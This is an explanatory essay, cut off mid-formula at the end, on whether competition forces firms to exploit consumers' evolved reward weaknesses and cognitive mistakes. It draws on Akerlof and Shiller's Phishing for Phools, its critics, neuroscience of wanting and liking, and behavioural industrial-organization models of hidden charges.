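# Whether competitive markets inevitably exploit consumers' evolved reward weaknesses

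## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Economists have long disagreed about how well competition protects consumers. The usual view is that it protects them well, because a shop that overcharges loses its customers to the shop next door. Arnold Kling notes in *Phools and Their Money* that economists also tend to presume that a trade between consenting adults leaves both better off. In *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, an extract from their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue instead that competitive pressure "inevitably" draws firms into manipulation, because people have weaknesses that somebody can earn money from.

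Their opening example is the coin slot. In the 1890s a "slot machine" was any box that a coin unlocked, and such boxes sold chewing gum, cigars, opera glasses and a quick look at the city directory. From about 1893 the name also covered gambling machines, and in 1899 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that almost every saloon had between one and six of them. A Chicago company that started in 1891 as a cigar-vending business brought out a very successful gambling machine in 1897, as the Mills Novelty Company. The coin mechanism and the company's motives were the same for both products, but the cigar machine gave the customer something he already wanted, while the gambling machine gave him suspense and, on average, a loss.

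### Rewards without the benefit

People would keep feeding coins into the second machine partly because pleasure and craving evolved as rough signals of what helped an animal survive and reproduce. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes such signals as if-then rules, such as "if food tastes sweet, eat it now." This rule worked well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, but it responds to sweetness whether or not there is any fruit. An evolved reward weakness exists wherever a product can trigger the feeling while providing little or none of the benefit that the feeling used to signal.

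Biologists first observed the phenomenon in other animals. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. Male jewel beetles in Australia court beer bottles, which exaggerate the colour, gloss and texture of a female. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts a field test in which bottles attracted six males, the first within half an hour, and no beetle left its bottle until somebody moved it. Gull chicks peck at their parent's bill to get food, but they peck faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip, even though it doesn't look like a gull.

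Accounts of the gull experiments often oversimplify them. Ten Cate and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, point out that a famous earlier experiment, cited as proof that chicks prefer a red patch on the bill, recorded more pecks at a black one. It is also not certain why the striped rod works. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, found some evidence that chicks are born preferring food that is thin, red and striped, but could not rule out that the response is an accident of the nervous system.

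The stock human example of a supernormal stimulus is cheesecake. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* repeats the psychologist Steven Pinker's description of it as combining the sweetness of ripe fruit, the fats of nuts and meat, and the coolness of fresh water in one mouthful. The same article notes that researchers still disagree about what distinguishes supernormal stimuli from ordinary ones and whether seeking them out is harmful. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) reported that animals preferred intense sweetness to cocaine, but it describes extending this result to human soft drinks as speculation.

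The wider idea behind these examples is evolutionary mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which natural selection favoured it, or makes the trait worse at producing it. The change need not be harmful. A mouse in a place without cats has escape reflexes that never do their job, but it is better off. A mismatch can also bring both benefit and harm. On Cofnas's account, the suburban lawn exaggerates the green open country that our ancestors did well to settle in, and its owner enjoys looking at it, but some of the chemicals that keep it so green are harmful. Showing that a product uses a cue we evolved to respond to, as most good cooking does, is therefore not enough to show that it exploits consumers.

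A better reason for suspicion is the finding in neuroscience that wanting a thing and liking it depend on partly separate brain processes. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do, and researchers use this as a measure of liking. When experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats never again sought food of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips when sugar solution was put in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats worked harder for food but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

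Something similar happens in people. Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge on food. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became dependent reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed at the same high level. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time, which suggests that uncertainty may be part of the appeal of slot machines.

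Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes both of these from considered desires, which a person would state and defend. Cue-triggered wanting usually strengthens considered desires, but it can also work against them. In one experiment he describes, thirsty volunteers who had seen smiling faces, flashed too briefly to notice, poured more of a drink and offered to pay more for it than volunteers who had seen neutral faces, though their reported mood had not changed. Other laboratories have had mixed success repeating subliminal effects of this sort, so the result deserves some caution.

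This matters for economics because a purchase is good evidence that the buyer wanted the product at that moment, but weaker evidence that the buyer enjoyed it or would endorse the choice later. How much weaker depends on the product. Robinson and Berridge built their theory to explain addiction in vulnerable people, and even with heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try it become addicted. Most shoppers presumably like what they want most of the time.

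### Mistakes about the deal

Most economic research on exploitation is about mistakes, which consumers can make without any craving. A customer may fail to notice a delivery charge (an error of attention), sign up for a free trial sure that she will cancel it (an error of forecasting), or misjudge what a loan will cost once the interest compounds (an error of arithmetic).

Akerlof and Shiller's account covers both kinds of weakness. They define "phishing" as getting people to do what serves the phisher and not the target, and a "phool" as anyone who falls for it. Some phools act on information designed to mislead them. Others go wrong through their own psychology, either because emotion overrides their common sense or because a cognitive bias distorts their picture of the facts. The New York Review of Books' review of their book gives an example of each psychological cause. One investor is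 carried away by the thought of being rich in three months, and another assumes that house prices will rise for the next twenty years because they rose for the last twenty.

The distinction matters in practice because a clear price label may correct a mistake about the price but does little for somebody with a craving. Akerlof and Shiller describe Mollie, a Las Vegas gambler who knows that she will lose. Evolved responses can change with experience, however, as when Ross-Smith's gull chicks quickly adjusted their pecking.

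Present bias sits between the two kinds of weakness. It means giving immediate rewards more weight than one's own longer-term plans would give them. Economists commonly write the value that a person places today on a stream of present and future satisfactions as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where δ is ordinary patience and β, when it is less than 1, is an extra discount on everything that does not happen now. Take δ = 1 and β = ½, and suppose that a treat brings 6 units of pleasure at once and costs 10 units of health or money the day after. Seen from the day before, both effects lie in the future, so the treat is worth ½ × (6 − 10) = −2, and the person plans to refuse it. When the moment comes, the pleasure counts in full and the cost still counts half: 6 − ½ × 10 = +1. She buys it.

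What happens next depends on whether she expected this. Economists call a consumer naive if she misjudges part of a product's price or value, or her own future behaviour. If she is naive in this example, she expects to stick to her plan and takes no precautions. A sophisticated consumer foresees the hidden part of the deal and can avoid it. In this case, she knows the day before that she will give in, and would give up as much as 2 units to keep the treat out of reach. "Naive" does not mean unintelligent, and the same person can be sophisticated about bank charges and naive about exercise.

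Mollie doesn't fit well as either a naive or a sophisticated buyer, because she foresees the loss and cannot avoid it. Models that divide buyers into these two types were built for hidden fees and plans that people fail to keep, and they fit compulsion poorly. We can therefore learn little about products that people crave just from a finding that competition does or does not return hidden fees to customers.

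### Competition and blind search

The other half of the question is what competition does. Suppose a gum machine in a railway station costs its owner $4 a week, counting the gum, the rent, the repairs and whatever the owner's money and time would have earned elsewhere. It takes in $10 a week, so the owner makes $6 of profit in the economist's sense. Under free entry, where nothing stops newcomers from setting up in the same trade, that profit attracts other people with machines. They cut prices or split the customers until a typical machine takes in about $4. Economists call this zero profit, though the owners still earn a normal living.

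Competition is expected to protect buyers because new firms can enter the market freely and undercut any firm that overcharges. Akerlof and Shiller's argument also depends on free entry, because a firm with no profit to spare may be unable to pass up a profitable trick that its rivals use. Real markets are often less open. A patent, a licence or a trusted brand can protect a firm's profits, so that it can survive without exploiting its customers, but it can also exploit them with less pressure from rivals.

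Firms can exploit a weakness without intending to, or even knowing that it exists. Ross-Smith notes that a preference for exaggerated cues can stay hidden until an animal meets a stimulus that triggers it. Researchers found the striped red rod by presenting chicks with one model after another and counting pecks, and nobody could have worked it out by looking at gulls. Firms can also find such stimuli by trial and error. If one shopkeeper moves the sweets next to the till and sells more, the shop across the road can copy the arrangement without either of them needing to know why it works.

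Online companies have made this search systematic with A/B testing. A company shows version A of a page to one random group of visitors and version B to another, then keeps whichever earns more. Suppose 100,000 people see each version, and 3.0 per cent buy under A and 3.3 per cent under B. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, and the company adopts B. B may sell more because it describes the product more clearly, or because it puts the delivery charge where fewer people notice it. The sales figures would look the same in either case, so a company that runs hundreds of such tests will probably adopt some changes of each kind without knowing which are which.

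This kind of search is short-sighted, though, because a two-week test picks up extra sales but misses the customers who feel cheated and leave six months later. Whether a trick lasts depends a good deal on whether that later loss reaches the people who make the decisions.

### Four claims in one

The statement that markets inevitably exploit consumers' weaknesses combines at least four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

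1. Some firm will try to exploit any weakness that looks profitable.
2. The practice will survive competition, so that rivals, learning by customers and loss of reputation do not drive it out.
3. Buyers will end up worse off than well-informed buyers would.
4. Firms that refuse to take part will not survive.

The claim that some firm will try to exploit these weaknesses is the easiest to believe. Where entry is cheap and there are many firms, only one has to try, and firms will sometimes find exploitative practices by trial and error, without intending to. The claim that such practices will survive is much stronger, and it can fail for ordinary reasons, such as customers learning or a rival finding that it can make money by offering a plainer deal.

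The claim about harm needs a comparison. When the weakness is a mistake, the natural comparison is with well-informed buyers. That comparison is awkward for cravings, since Mollie is already well informed. The claim about harm can also be false when the claim about survival is true. For example, a hidden charge might persist for decades while competing firms return the proceeds to the same customers through lower prices.

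The last claim is the hardest to establish, and "inevitably" depends heavily on it. One honest firm that prospered for years against exploitative rivals, without special protection, would refute it as a universal claim, but would not show that the rivals' customers are unharmed.

The evidence from the coin machines of the 1890s is mixed. Inventors and saloon keepers certainly tried to exploit players' weaknesses. The gambling machines spread through the saloons, and by Akerlof and Shiller's account regulators, rather than competitors, pushed them to the margins. This supports the claim that exploitation survives competition, at least over a few years. The newspaper's remark that the players were sure to lose in the end suggests harm, although a man who loses a nickel on an evening's excitement has not necessarily made a mistake. There is little evidence about what happens to firms that refuse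 to exploit customers. The machines were in "almost every saloon", and nobody seems to have recorded how the few without one fared. Machines that sold only gum and chocolate stayed in business, but they sold a different product, so their survival doesn't show whether a saloon could do without the gambling trade.

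## The argument that competition forces firms to exploit

Akerlof and Shiller combine two ideas that long predate their book. Psychologists have found that people make predictable mistakes, and economists hold that someone soon takes any opportunity for unusual profit. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the combination to conversations about 25 years earlier with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman told him that psychology starts by viewing humans as error-prone machines, while economics starts from equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing what they are doing. If both are right, someone should be making money from people's errors.

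The introduction to their book, published in Dutch as *De economie van list en bedrog* (2017), illustrates equilibrium with a supermarket checkout. Each shopper joins the shortest queue, so the queues end up about the same length. Business people look for unusual profits in much the same way, and some will find them in other people's weaknesses. The argument has the following steps.

1. Buyers have weaknesses: they predictably choose some things that are not good for them.
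2. Firms can earn more than the ordinary profit from some of these weaknesses.
3. In a free market, somebody takes every opportunity for more than the ordinary profit.
4. Therefore some firm will exploit every weakness that pays. This state of the market is a phishing equilibrium.
5. Managers who refuse to exploit customers lose their places to managers with fewer scruples.
6. Therefore even firms run by honest people will usually have to exploit their customers in order to survive.

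The conclusion that honest firms must join in depends heavily on the claim about managers, but the much weaker conclusion that some firm will exploit each profitable weakness does not. Akerlof and Shiller qualify the stronger conclusion with "usually", although they use "inevitably" earlier in the same preface.

Neither Akerlof nor Shiller opposes markets. In *Fraud, Fools, And Financial Markets*, Shiller (2015) calls their thesis a codicil to Adam Smith, an addition that leaves the rest of Smith's argument standing. *The Invisible Scam* (Washington Monthly, 2015) quotes their view that free markets produce some deals that are good for both sides and others that are good only for the seller.

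### What buyers really want

Akerlof and Shiller explain how people can choose badly in a free market by distinguishing tastes for what would be good for us from the tastes that determine what we buy. They picture the second kind as a monkey sitting on the shopper's shoulder.

Akerlof and Shiller's monkey example draws on a real experiment in which the economist Keith Chen and the psychologists Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade with money. The monkeys loved fruit rolls filled with marshmallow. Akerlof and Shiller imagine giving a large population of capuchins a good income and letting unregulated, profit-seeking human firms sell them anything they would pay for. They expect the monkeys would get what they chose and end up malnourished, exhausted, addicted and sick.

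Economics students learn that a competitive equilibrium is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Akerlof and Shiller accept this result, but say the equilibrium is optimal for the monkey's tastes and not for what we really want. They present this as a small adjustment to standard theory with large consequences.

The capuchin thought experiment explains the idea well, but it is weak evidence about human markets. Unlike the capuchins, people can sue, complain to newspapers, warn each other and open shops that sell something better. The dispute is largely about whether these responses are enough to prevent exploitation.

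Telling the two kinds of taste apart is also a problem. Akerlof and Shiller appeal to outcomes that "no one could possibly want", which they find in personal finances, the stability of the economy, health and the quality of government. On health, they write that no one wants to be obese, and they cite a study of more than 120,000 people, mostly nurses, who gained an average of 3.35 pounds every four years. Statistical analysis associated 1.69 pounds of that gain with potato chips.

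That is surely right, but people buy a bag of chips, and they may want the chips and regret the weight. David Gordon makes this objection in *Phishing for Phools*, a review in The Austrian, the magazine of the free-market Mises Institute. He argues that disliking a foreseeable result of a choice does not show that the choice went against one's real preferences. Kling adds that nobody sets out to sell an unstable economy or a bad government, which are at most by-products of what people do for profit. Bad outcomes are a reason to look for mistaken purchases, but identifying them requires a separate standard of harm.

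The first step of the argument holds despite these objections, because it requires only that consumers make some predictable errors. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University and another hostile reviewer, treats this step as too obvious to need a book.

### Wants that producers create

Akerlof and Shiller claim that sellers also create new weaknesses. According to The New York Review of Books, they cite John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that by 2030 living standards would rise eightfold and the working week would shrink to fifteen hours. Living standards are roughly on course, but the working week is still far longer than fifteen hours. Akerlof and Shiller argue that this is because markets keep generating new desires, so people go on working to pay for them.

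The idea has a well-known forerunner, which Akerlof and Shiller do not acknowledge, according to Tabarrok's *A Phool and His Money*. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described a "dependence effect", in which the process of satisfying wants also creates them. He reasoned that if people want a product only after somebody has made and advertised it, the want cannot be urgent, so a rich society loses little by producing fewer such things and more public services.

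Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that our innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. But he argued that nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and that it would be absurd to conclude from this that literature is worthless. Few people object when schools deliberately instil a taste for poetry.

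Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. He argued that each producer tries to, but must compete with other producers and with the example of friends and neighbours, and that consumers still choose among what is offered. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want.

Hayek seems right that a want's origin does not settle its value, and this defeats any argument that a want is worthless because advertising produced it. It is a weaker objection to Akerlof and Shiller, whose argument does not require any single firm to control its customers, only that some customers respond to a lure often enough to cover its cost. Hayek's point also implies that a want has no special standing because it is innate.

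### Turning a weakness into a profit

Akerlof and Shiller's first worked example is Cinnabon, a bakery chain that Rich Komen and his son Greg founded in Seattle in 1985. Its cinnamon roll has 880 calories and a thick layer of frosting. The company placed its bakeries in airports and shopping malls, where people in a hurry would smell the cinnamon, and it displayed the calorie count where customers would not easily find it. It grew to more than 750 bakeries in over thirty countries. Akerlof and Shiller argue that somebody else would sooner or later have had a similar idea if the Komens had not, and they do not claim that the Komens were unusually cunning.

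Kling doubts that anybody was exploited. Customers know that an iced bun is unhealthy, and he observes that the vast majority of people who smell the cinnamon walk on. Akerlof and Shiller give no data on how many buyers would rather have resisted. Kling also sees nothing wrong with the company choosing busy locations and an appealing smell.

The chain's growth is good evidence that the smell and the locations sell rolls. It is little evidence of whether customers regret buying them, for the same reason that a successful A/B test does not show why a web page sold more.

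Mark-ups on complicated purchases are better evidence for the argument. The reviewer in *Regulation*, a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is not very worried by the book's advertising examples, since at worst people buy too many oranges and dress shirts, but accepts that the stakes are higher elsewhere. Akerlof and Shiller calculate that one car buyer in three pays about $2,000 more than the lowest price the salesman would have taken. Kling agrees that most people lack the financial knowledge to choose the best mortgage and are open to exploitation there. So even unsympathetic reviewers accept that exploiting some weaknesses is profitable, at least when the purchase is rare, expensive and hard to understand.

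In his review for The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds it convincing that if a company can make money by deceiving or manipulating people, somebody will create it, and it will prosper unless the law stops it. But he objects that "phishing" lumps together practices that work differently. Closing costs on a house exploit people's trouble with complexity, tobacco relies on addiction and unrealistic optimism, and expensive credit card debt relies on present bias. He would rather ask how many buyers have each bias and under what conditions firms can profit from it.

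Akerlof and Shiller want a general account based on the stories people tell themselves. Sunstein doubts that such an account produces falsifiable predictions. Kling similarly worries that they give no criteria for predicting which markets will have phishing equilibria. This is a serious fault in a theory about all markets. If any popular product that harms some of its buyers counts as a phish, it is hard to imagine a market that would be evidence against the theory.

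### Profit in protecting buyers

The claim that somebody takes every profitable opportunity creates a problem for Akerlof and Shiller. Gary Galles, an economist at Pepperdine University, points out in a review for the Independent Institute, another free-market think tank, that entrepreneurs who miss nothing will also notice that people would pay for protection. He concludes that entrepreneurs will stop every trick they can find a way to stop for less than the benefit of stopping it. Thornton's review essay *Phishing for Phools* (2016), which shares the book's title, lists some of the results: warranties, money-back guarantees, brand names that firms have reason to protect, and *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products.

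This objection is partly right, because Akerlof and Shiller cannot assume that entrepreneurs spot every weakness and overlook every remedy. But a business that protects consumers also needs paying customers. Suppose a trick costs a million buyers $10 each, and a $1 million investigation would end it. The investigation would save buyers ten times what it cost. But a magazine that paid for it and published the findings would earn money only from people who bought a copy, and everyone else could hear the news from a friend. If 50,000 people paid $5 each, the magazine would take in $250,000 and lose $750,000. Buyers who don't know they have a weakness are even less likely to pay, and Galles's own argument is conditional on people recognising the harm.

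Gordon goes further. He argues that a baker who keeps producing what customers want has nothing to fear, but a trickster could be exposed at any time, and that as long as this threat exists, nobody has proved that there is an equilibrium. This standard is too strict. A market could contain a steady amount of trickery even if each trick lasted only a year or two, just as checkout queues stay about equal in length because new shoppers replace those who leave.

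We should therefore expect the profit motive to produce both people who trick buyers and people who protect them. The number of each will depend on how easily buyers can recognise the harm and whether people can get paid for exposing it.

### From some firms to every firm

An honest firm comes under pressure to exploit its customers when its rivals do. In the gum machine example, competition left a typical machine with costs and takings of $4 a week. Suppose a trick, such as a window that makes the portions look larger, brings in an extra $1 a week. The first owners to use it make a profit of $1 a week, until newcomers with the same trick bring the takings of a typical machine that uses it back down to $4. A machine beside it without the trick then takes in $3, so its owner loses $1 a week.

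In an interview with ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, Shiller says that when margins are narrow, a business that doesn't use the tricks will fail, so competition makes phishing stronger. Akerlof and Shiller say that managers who restrain themselves likewise "tend to be replaced by others with fewer moral qualms."

The arithmetic works only if the honest owner has the same costs as rivals, competes for the same customers and gains none of them by being honest. The honest owner survives by running the machine for $3, or if enough passers-by learn which machine gives a fair portion. Sunstein writes only that honest companies "may well be at a competitive disadvantage". He also suggests that a market may divide, with sophisticated buyers going to some sellers and phools to others. An honest firm can then survive by selling to the sophisticated buyers, though this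 does not help the phools.

Galles also objects that people care how they earn their money, and that many would accept a lower return from a business they consider ethical. This does little to counter the claim that some firm will exploit a weakness, but it counts more against the claim that every firm must. An owner willing to earn $3 a week when $4 is available elsewhere can keep the honest machine running indefinitely, as long as no outside shareholders or lenders can demand the other dollar.

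The preface contains no data on how often owners replace scrupulous managers. Kling believes that in many markets competition, cultural norms and regulation together ensure that mainly decent firms survive, but he gives no figures either. If Shiller's version is right, exploitation should be worse where margins are thinner. Yet in the same interview he found it plausible, though he said he had not researched it, that phishing favours large firms with established reputations. Such firms are often freer than a small shop to refuse to exploit their customers.

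Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default, are probably the best example supporting the selection argument. They built their reputations over almost a century, and for much of that time earned their income from book sales and small fees. Later, the investment banks that created the securities began paying for the ratings. As Akerlof told the IMF, an agency that gave a low rating would then lose business, while investors went on trusting the ratings. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and the crash came when people found out.

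Critics dispute how much of this to blame on free competition. Kling notes that many banks kept the securities they had created, which suggests that they had deceived themselves. Kling also notes that regulators had given the agencies their central role. Thornton argues that the government's approval of particular agencies kept new competitors out. The case also differs from most shops because the banks paid for the ratings and wanted them to be too high, while investors relied on them. An honest agency lost customers because inflated ratings harmed the investors rather than the banks that paid. At a bakery, the person who pays is also the one who may regret the purchase, so an honest baker has at least some chance of winning customers.

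### Norms, regulators and heroes

Akerlof and Shiller themselves say that exploitation has limits. They write in the preface that civil society and social norms "place some brakes" on phishing, and they devote a chapter to the people who resist it. The Cato Institute's review gives the fullest account of these "heroes", who include Harvey Washington Wiley, the first head of what became the US Food and Drug Administration, and Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink, whose work led to the organisation that publishes *Consumer Reports*. The business heroes are members of chambers of commerce and Better Business Bureaus, which collect complaints about local firms. Shiller also told ProMarket that most people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, an observation he takes from Adam Smith.

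Akerlof and Shiller accept a theory of regulation that they call "weak capture", in which industries influence the agencies that regulate them, but regulation still constrains the industries and does more good than harm. The Cato review objects that Akerlof and Shiller admit companies can phish regulators too, but do not explain how to prevent it. It cites Harry Markopolos, an investigator who spent years trying to convince the Securities and Exchange Commission that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud. Akerlof and Shiller blame the agency's budget for that failure.

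Thornton thinks that private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus undermine the idea of a phishing equilibrium. These bodies do count against the claim that exploitation is inevitable. But they fit quite well with the claim that a single honest firm is under pressure, because firms losing business to cheats have a good reason to organise against them. Akerlof and Shiller write that conscientious businesses with good products have economic as well as moral reasons to expose phishermen, a line that Galles quotes against them.

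The chapter on heroes also partly meets Kling's demand for criteria. Gordon quotes its conclusion that we mostly get what we expect when we can measure the quality of what we buy. Akerlof and Shiller say we are much less protected against psychological phishing, such as appeals to the urge to break a diet or a budget. This implies that exploitation should last longest where quality is hard to measure or buyers are fighting their own impulses.

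Smoking shows that norms can weaken even a craving. Akerlof and Shiller report that the proportion of Americans who smoke has fallen by more than half. They credit disapproval of smoking, both by other people and by smokers themselves, though taxes, health warnings and indoor bans presumably helped. People disapprove far less of drinking, even though a British expert panel that included harm to others ranked alcohol as the most harmful drug. Brewers and cigarette companies both sell for profit to people who may struggle to stop, so norms and laws probably explain the difference better than competition does.

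## Models of when competition protects naive buyers and when it fails

Akerlof and Shiller argue mostly from examples. Other economists have studied the same problem with mathematical models, usually of charges that some buyers overlook. In the simplest of these models, every firm adds the hidden charge, but competition makes them give all the money back.

### A market with a hidden charge

*Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi 2018), a survey of research on firms and fallible consumers, sets out a model that captures many of the others. Two firms sell similar products at opposite ends of a street, and buyers live at even intervals along it. Each buyer wants one unit, which costs a firm c to supply, and would pay up to t to avoid walking the length of the street. The larger t is, the more a firm can charge nearby buyers before they go to the other firm, so t measures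 market power.

Each firm sets an anticipated price, f, which all buyers compare, and an additional price of up to a_max, which is charged later. A share α of buyers are naive and ignore the additional price until they have to pay it. The rest are sophisticated and, in the basic version of the model, avoid it at no cost.

With c = $20, t = $5 and, at first, no hidden charge, both firms charge $25, and each sells to half the street at a margin of $5. A firm that cut its price by $1 would win another tenth of the buyers, but 60 per cent of the market at a $4 margin is worth less than 50 per cent at $5. Raising the price by $1 would also lower profit, since it would leave the firm with 40 per cent of the market at a $6 margin.

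Now let all the buyers be naive and a_max be $30. Nobody considers the additional price when choosing, so both firms charge the full $30. If the anticipated price stayed at $25, the margin would be $35, and a firm would gain a lot by cutting $1 to win another tenth of the market. Both firms keep cutting until the margin is back to $5, which happens at an anticipated price of −$5. They pay people $5 to become customers and then collect $30. The total is $25, exactly what informed buyers pay. This is the safety-in-markets result. The general formula is

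f = c + t − α·a_max

and it holds as long as the two firms are really competing for the same buyers.

| Market | Anticipated price | Naive buyers pay | Sophisticated buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers naive | −$5 | $25 | – |
| Half naive | $10 | $40 | $10 |
| One in ten naive | $22 | $52 | $22 |
| All naive, anticipated price cannot fall below $0 | $0 | $30 | – |

When only half the buyers are naive, the firms still take $25 from the average customer, but naive buyers pay $40 and sophisticated buyers pay $10, half of what the product costs to supply. The naive buyers cross-subsidize the sophisticated ones. Because their payments finance a discount that every buyer receives, naive buyers do worse the rarer they are, and educating some of them harms those who remain naive.

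In the first row of the table, the hidden charge survives competition but leaves nobody worse off than an informed buyer would be. A firm that charged $25 upfront with no hidden charge would still find no customers, because its rivals would look $30 cheaper. Heidhues and Kőszegi report a more extreme result by Gottlieb and Smetters. If one profit-seeking firm competes with firms that want only to help their customers but must break even, the same outcome can persist, because customers would turn down the better deal.

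Competition also helps naive buyers more than informed ones in this model. Suppose the product is worth $60 to everyone. A monopolist would charge everyone $60, then charge naive buyers another $30. Perfect competition would bring each group's total down to $20, which saves informed buyers $40 and naive buyers $70.

Portuguese driving schools provide some evidence that competition mainly lowers the prices that buyers anticipate. Seim and colleagues, whose study Heidhues and Kőszegi describe, found that the basic course was cheaper where more schools competed, but the extra lessons for people who failed the exam were not. Many students did not know about the extra fees when they enrolled.

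### Money pumps

Competition also limits what traders can take from people who keep changing their minds. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of a naive person with present bias (β = ½) who owns 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. A trader with no competitors offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, and she accepts because she currently wants equal consumption on the last two days. The next day she wants to consume more immediately, so the trader offers 1.84 for that day and 0.92 for the day after, and she accepts again. She ends up with less on every day than she started with. Economists call this a money pump or a Dutch book.

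If several traders compete for her business, they have to offer better terms. With the same two changes of mind, she then moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and back to 3, 2 and 1. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive economy no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she began with, however wrong she is about her own future behaviour.

The theorem assumes that preferences are "time-separable", meaning that the pleasure of consuming something today does not depend on what the person consumed on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition. The result also depends on trading being free. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that money pumps become plausible once trading has costs, though only for people who misjudge their future behaviour.

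Escaping the money pump is a fairly low standard of protection. Laibson gives a second example, in which a person who perfectly foresees her own present bias starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days. In a competitive market she ends with 3, 2 and 1. Nobody has cheated her, since the total is still 6, but by her own judgement on each day she is worse off than if she had been unable to trade. She takes the extra half unit on the first day because she knows she would draw on her savings the next day anyway.

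A contract that restricted a consumer's later choices would help her, but Laibson points out that it would have to be complex and that another firm might offer to undo it. In Gottlieb and Zhang's (2021) model of long-term contracts, however, the harm from present bias approaches zero as the contracts get longer.

### What breaks the protection

The safety-in-markets result holds only if firms can cut the anticipated price as far as competition pushes it, but few firms can pay people to become customers. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), in *Exploitative Innovation*, show that a firm offering such payments would attract people who take the money and never use the product. Firms also stop cutting if buyers suspect that a very low price hides a catch, so the buyers' distrust protects the firms' profits. Some countries limit price cuts by law, for example by requiring supermarkets to sell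 above the wholesale price.

With a price floor of $0, the naive buyers in the example pay $30, and the firms earn $10 on each of them instead of $5. The floor has no effect when half the buyers are naive, because the anticipated price is then $10 anyway. Price floors matter most where hidden charges are large compared with the cost of serving a customer. Heidhues and colleagues think this describes credit cards and bank accounts but not hotels, because a room is expensive to provide and guests will spend only so much on the minibar.

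Protection also fails when buyers cannot tell which offer is best. The economist Ran Spiegler modelled a market of "quacks", healers whose treatments have no effect. Each patient hears one story about each healer and one about somebody who went untreated, and expects each option to turn out as it did in the story. Suppose half of all patients recover whatever they do. With two healers, three patients in eight hear that at least one treatment worked and that doing nothing failed, so they are willing to pay. With ten healers, the share is almost half. Each healer also has some patients who heard a success story only about him, so competition does not push his price down to his costs.

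Random errors in judging value have a similar effect. In Laibson's model, where these errors follow a bell curve, going from ten competitors to a million cuts the mark-up over cost by only about two-thirds. The mark-up is also proportional to the size of the errors, so firms gain from making their products harder to judge.

Mexico's privatised pension system may be a real case of competition failing to protect naive buyers. The funds had nearly identical investments, and the industry was not very concentrated. Yet Hastings and colleagues calculated that 100 pesos deposited by a typical worker would be worth 95.4 pesos after fees five years later, even if the investments earned 5 per cent a year above inflation. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that a major reason was that savers paid little attention to price, especially where the sales force was large.

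Buyers can also lose when firms make no profit, so thin profits are poor evidence that customers are doing well. Suppose that competition is perfect (t = 0) and that the product costs $20 to supply but is worth only $15. The anticipated price falls to −$10, so naive buyers think they are getting a useful product and $10 in cash. They then pay the additional $30. In total they spend $20 on something worth $15, which no informed buyer would do, and the firms only cover their costs.

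Something like this may happen with films that studios do not show to critics before release. Brown and colleagues found that such films disappoint their audiences but earn more in America than reviewed films of similar quality. Heidhues and Kőszegi caution that other differences between the films are hard to rule out.

### Why rivals keep quiet

But a rival could expose the hidden charge. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could tell buyers about overpriced extras, offer a lower total price and keep part of the saving as profit. Galles's argument that entrepreneurs will sell protection to consumers relies on much the same idea.

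*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competition can fail to protect naive buyers. In its example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which the example assumes cost the hotel nothing to provide. If all guests are like this, competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room, makes all its extras free and warns everyone about Hilton's charges for them.

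A guest who understands the warning can still book the $80 room, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. If she values the inconvenience at $10, the stay costs her the equivalent of $90, so she has no reason to switch to Transparent. The campaign has cost Hilton money and helped its guests, but it has won Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The curse depends on how many buyers are naive, or "myopic" in Gabaix and Laibson's terms. If their share is α, the room costs $100 − $20α. An educated guest pays that plus $10 of inconvenience, and this is less than $100 only if α is more than one half. In general, firms can go on shrouding the add-on when

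α > e / p̄

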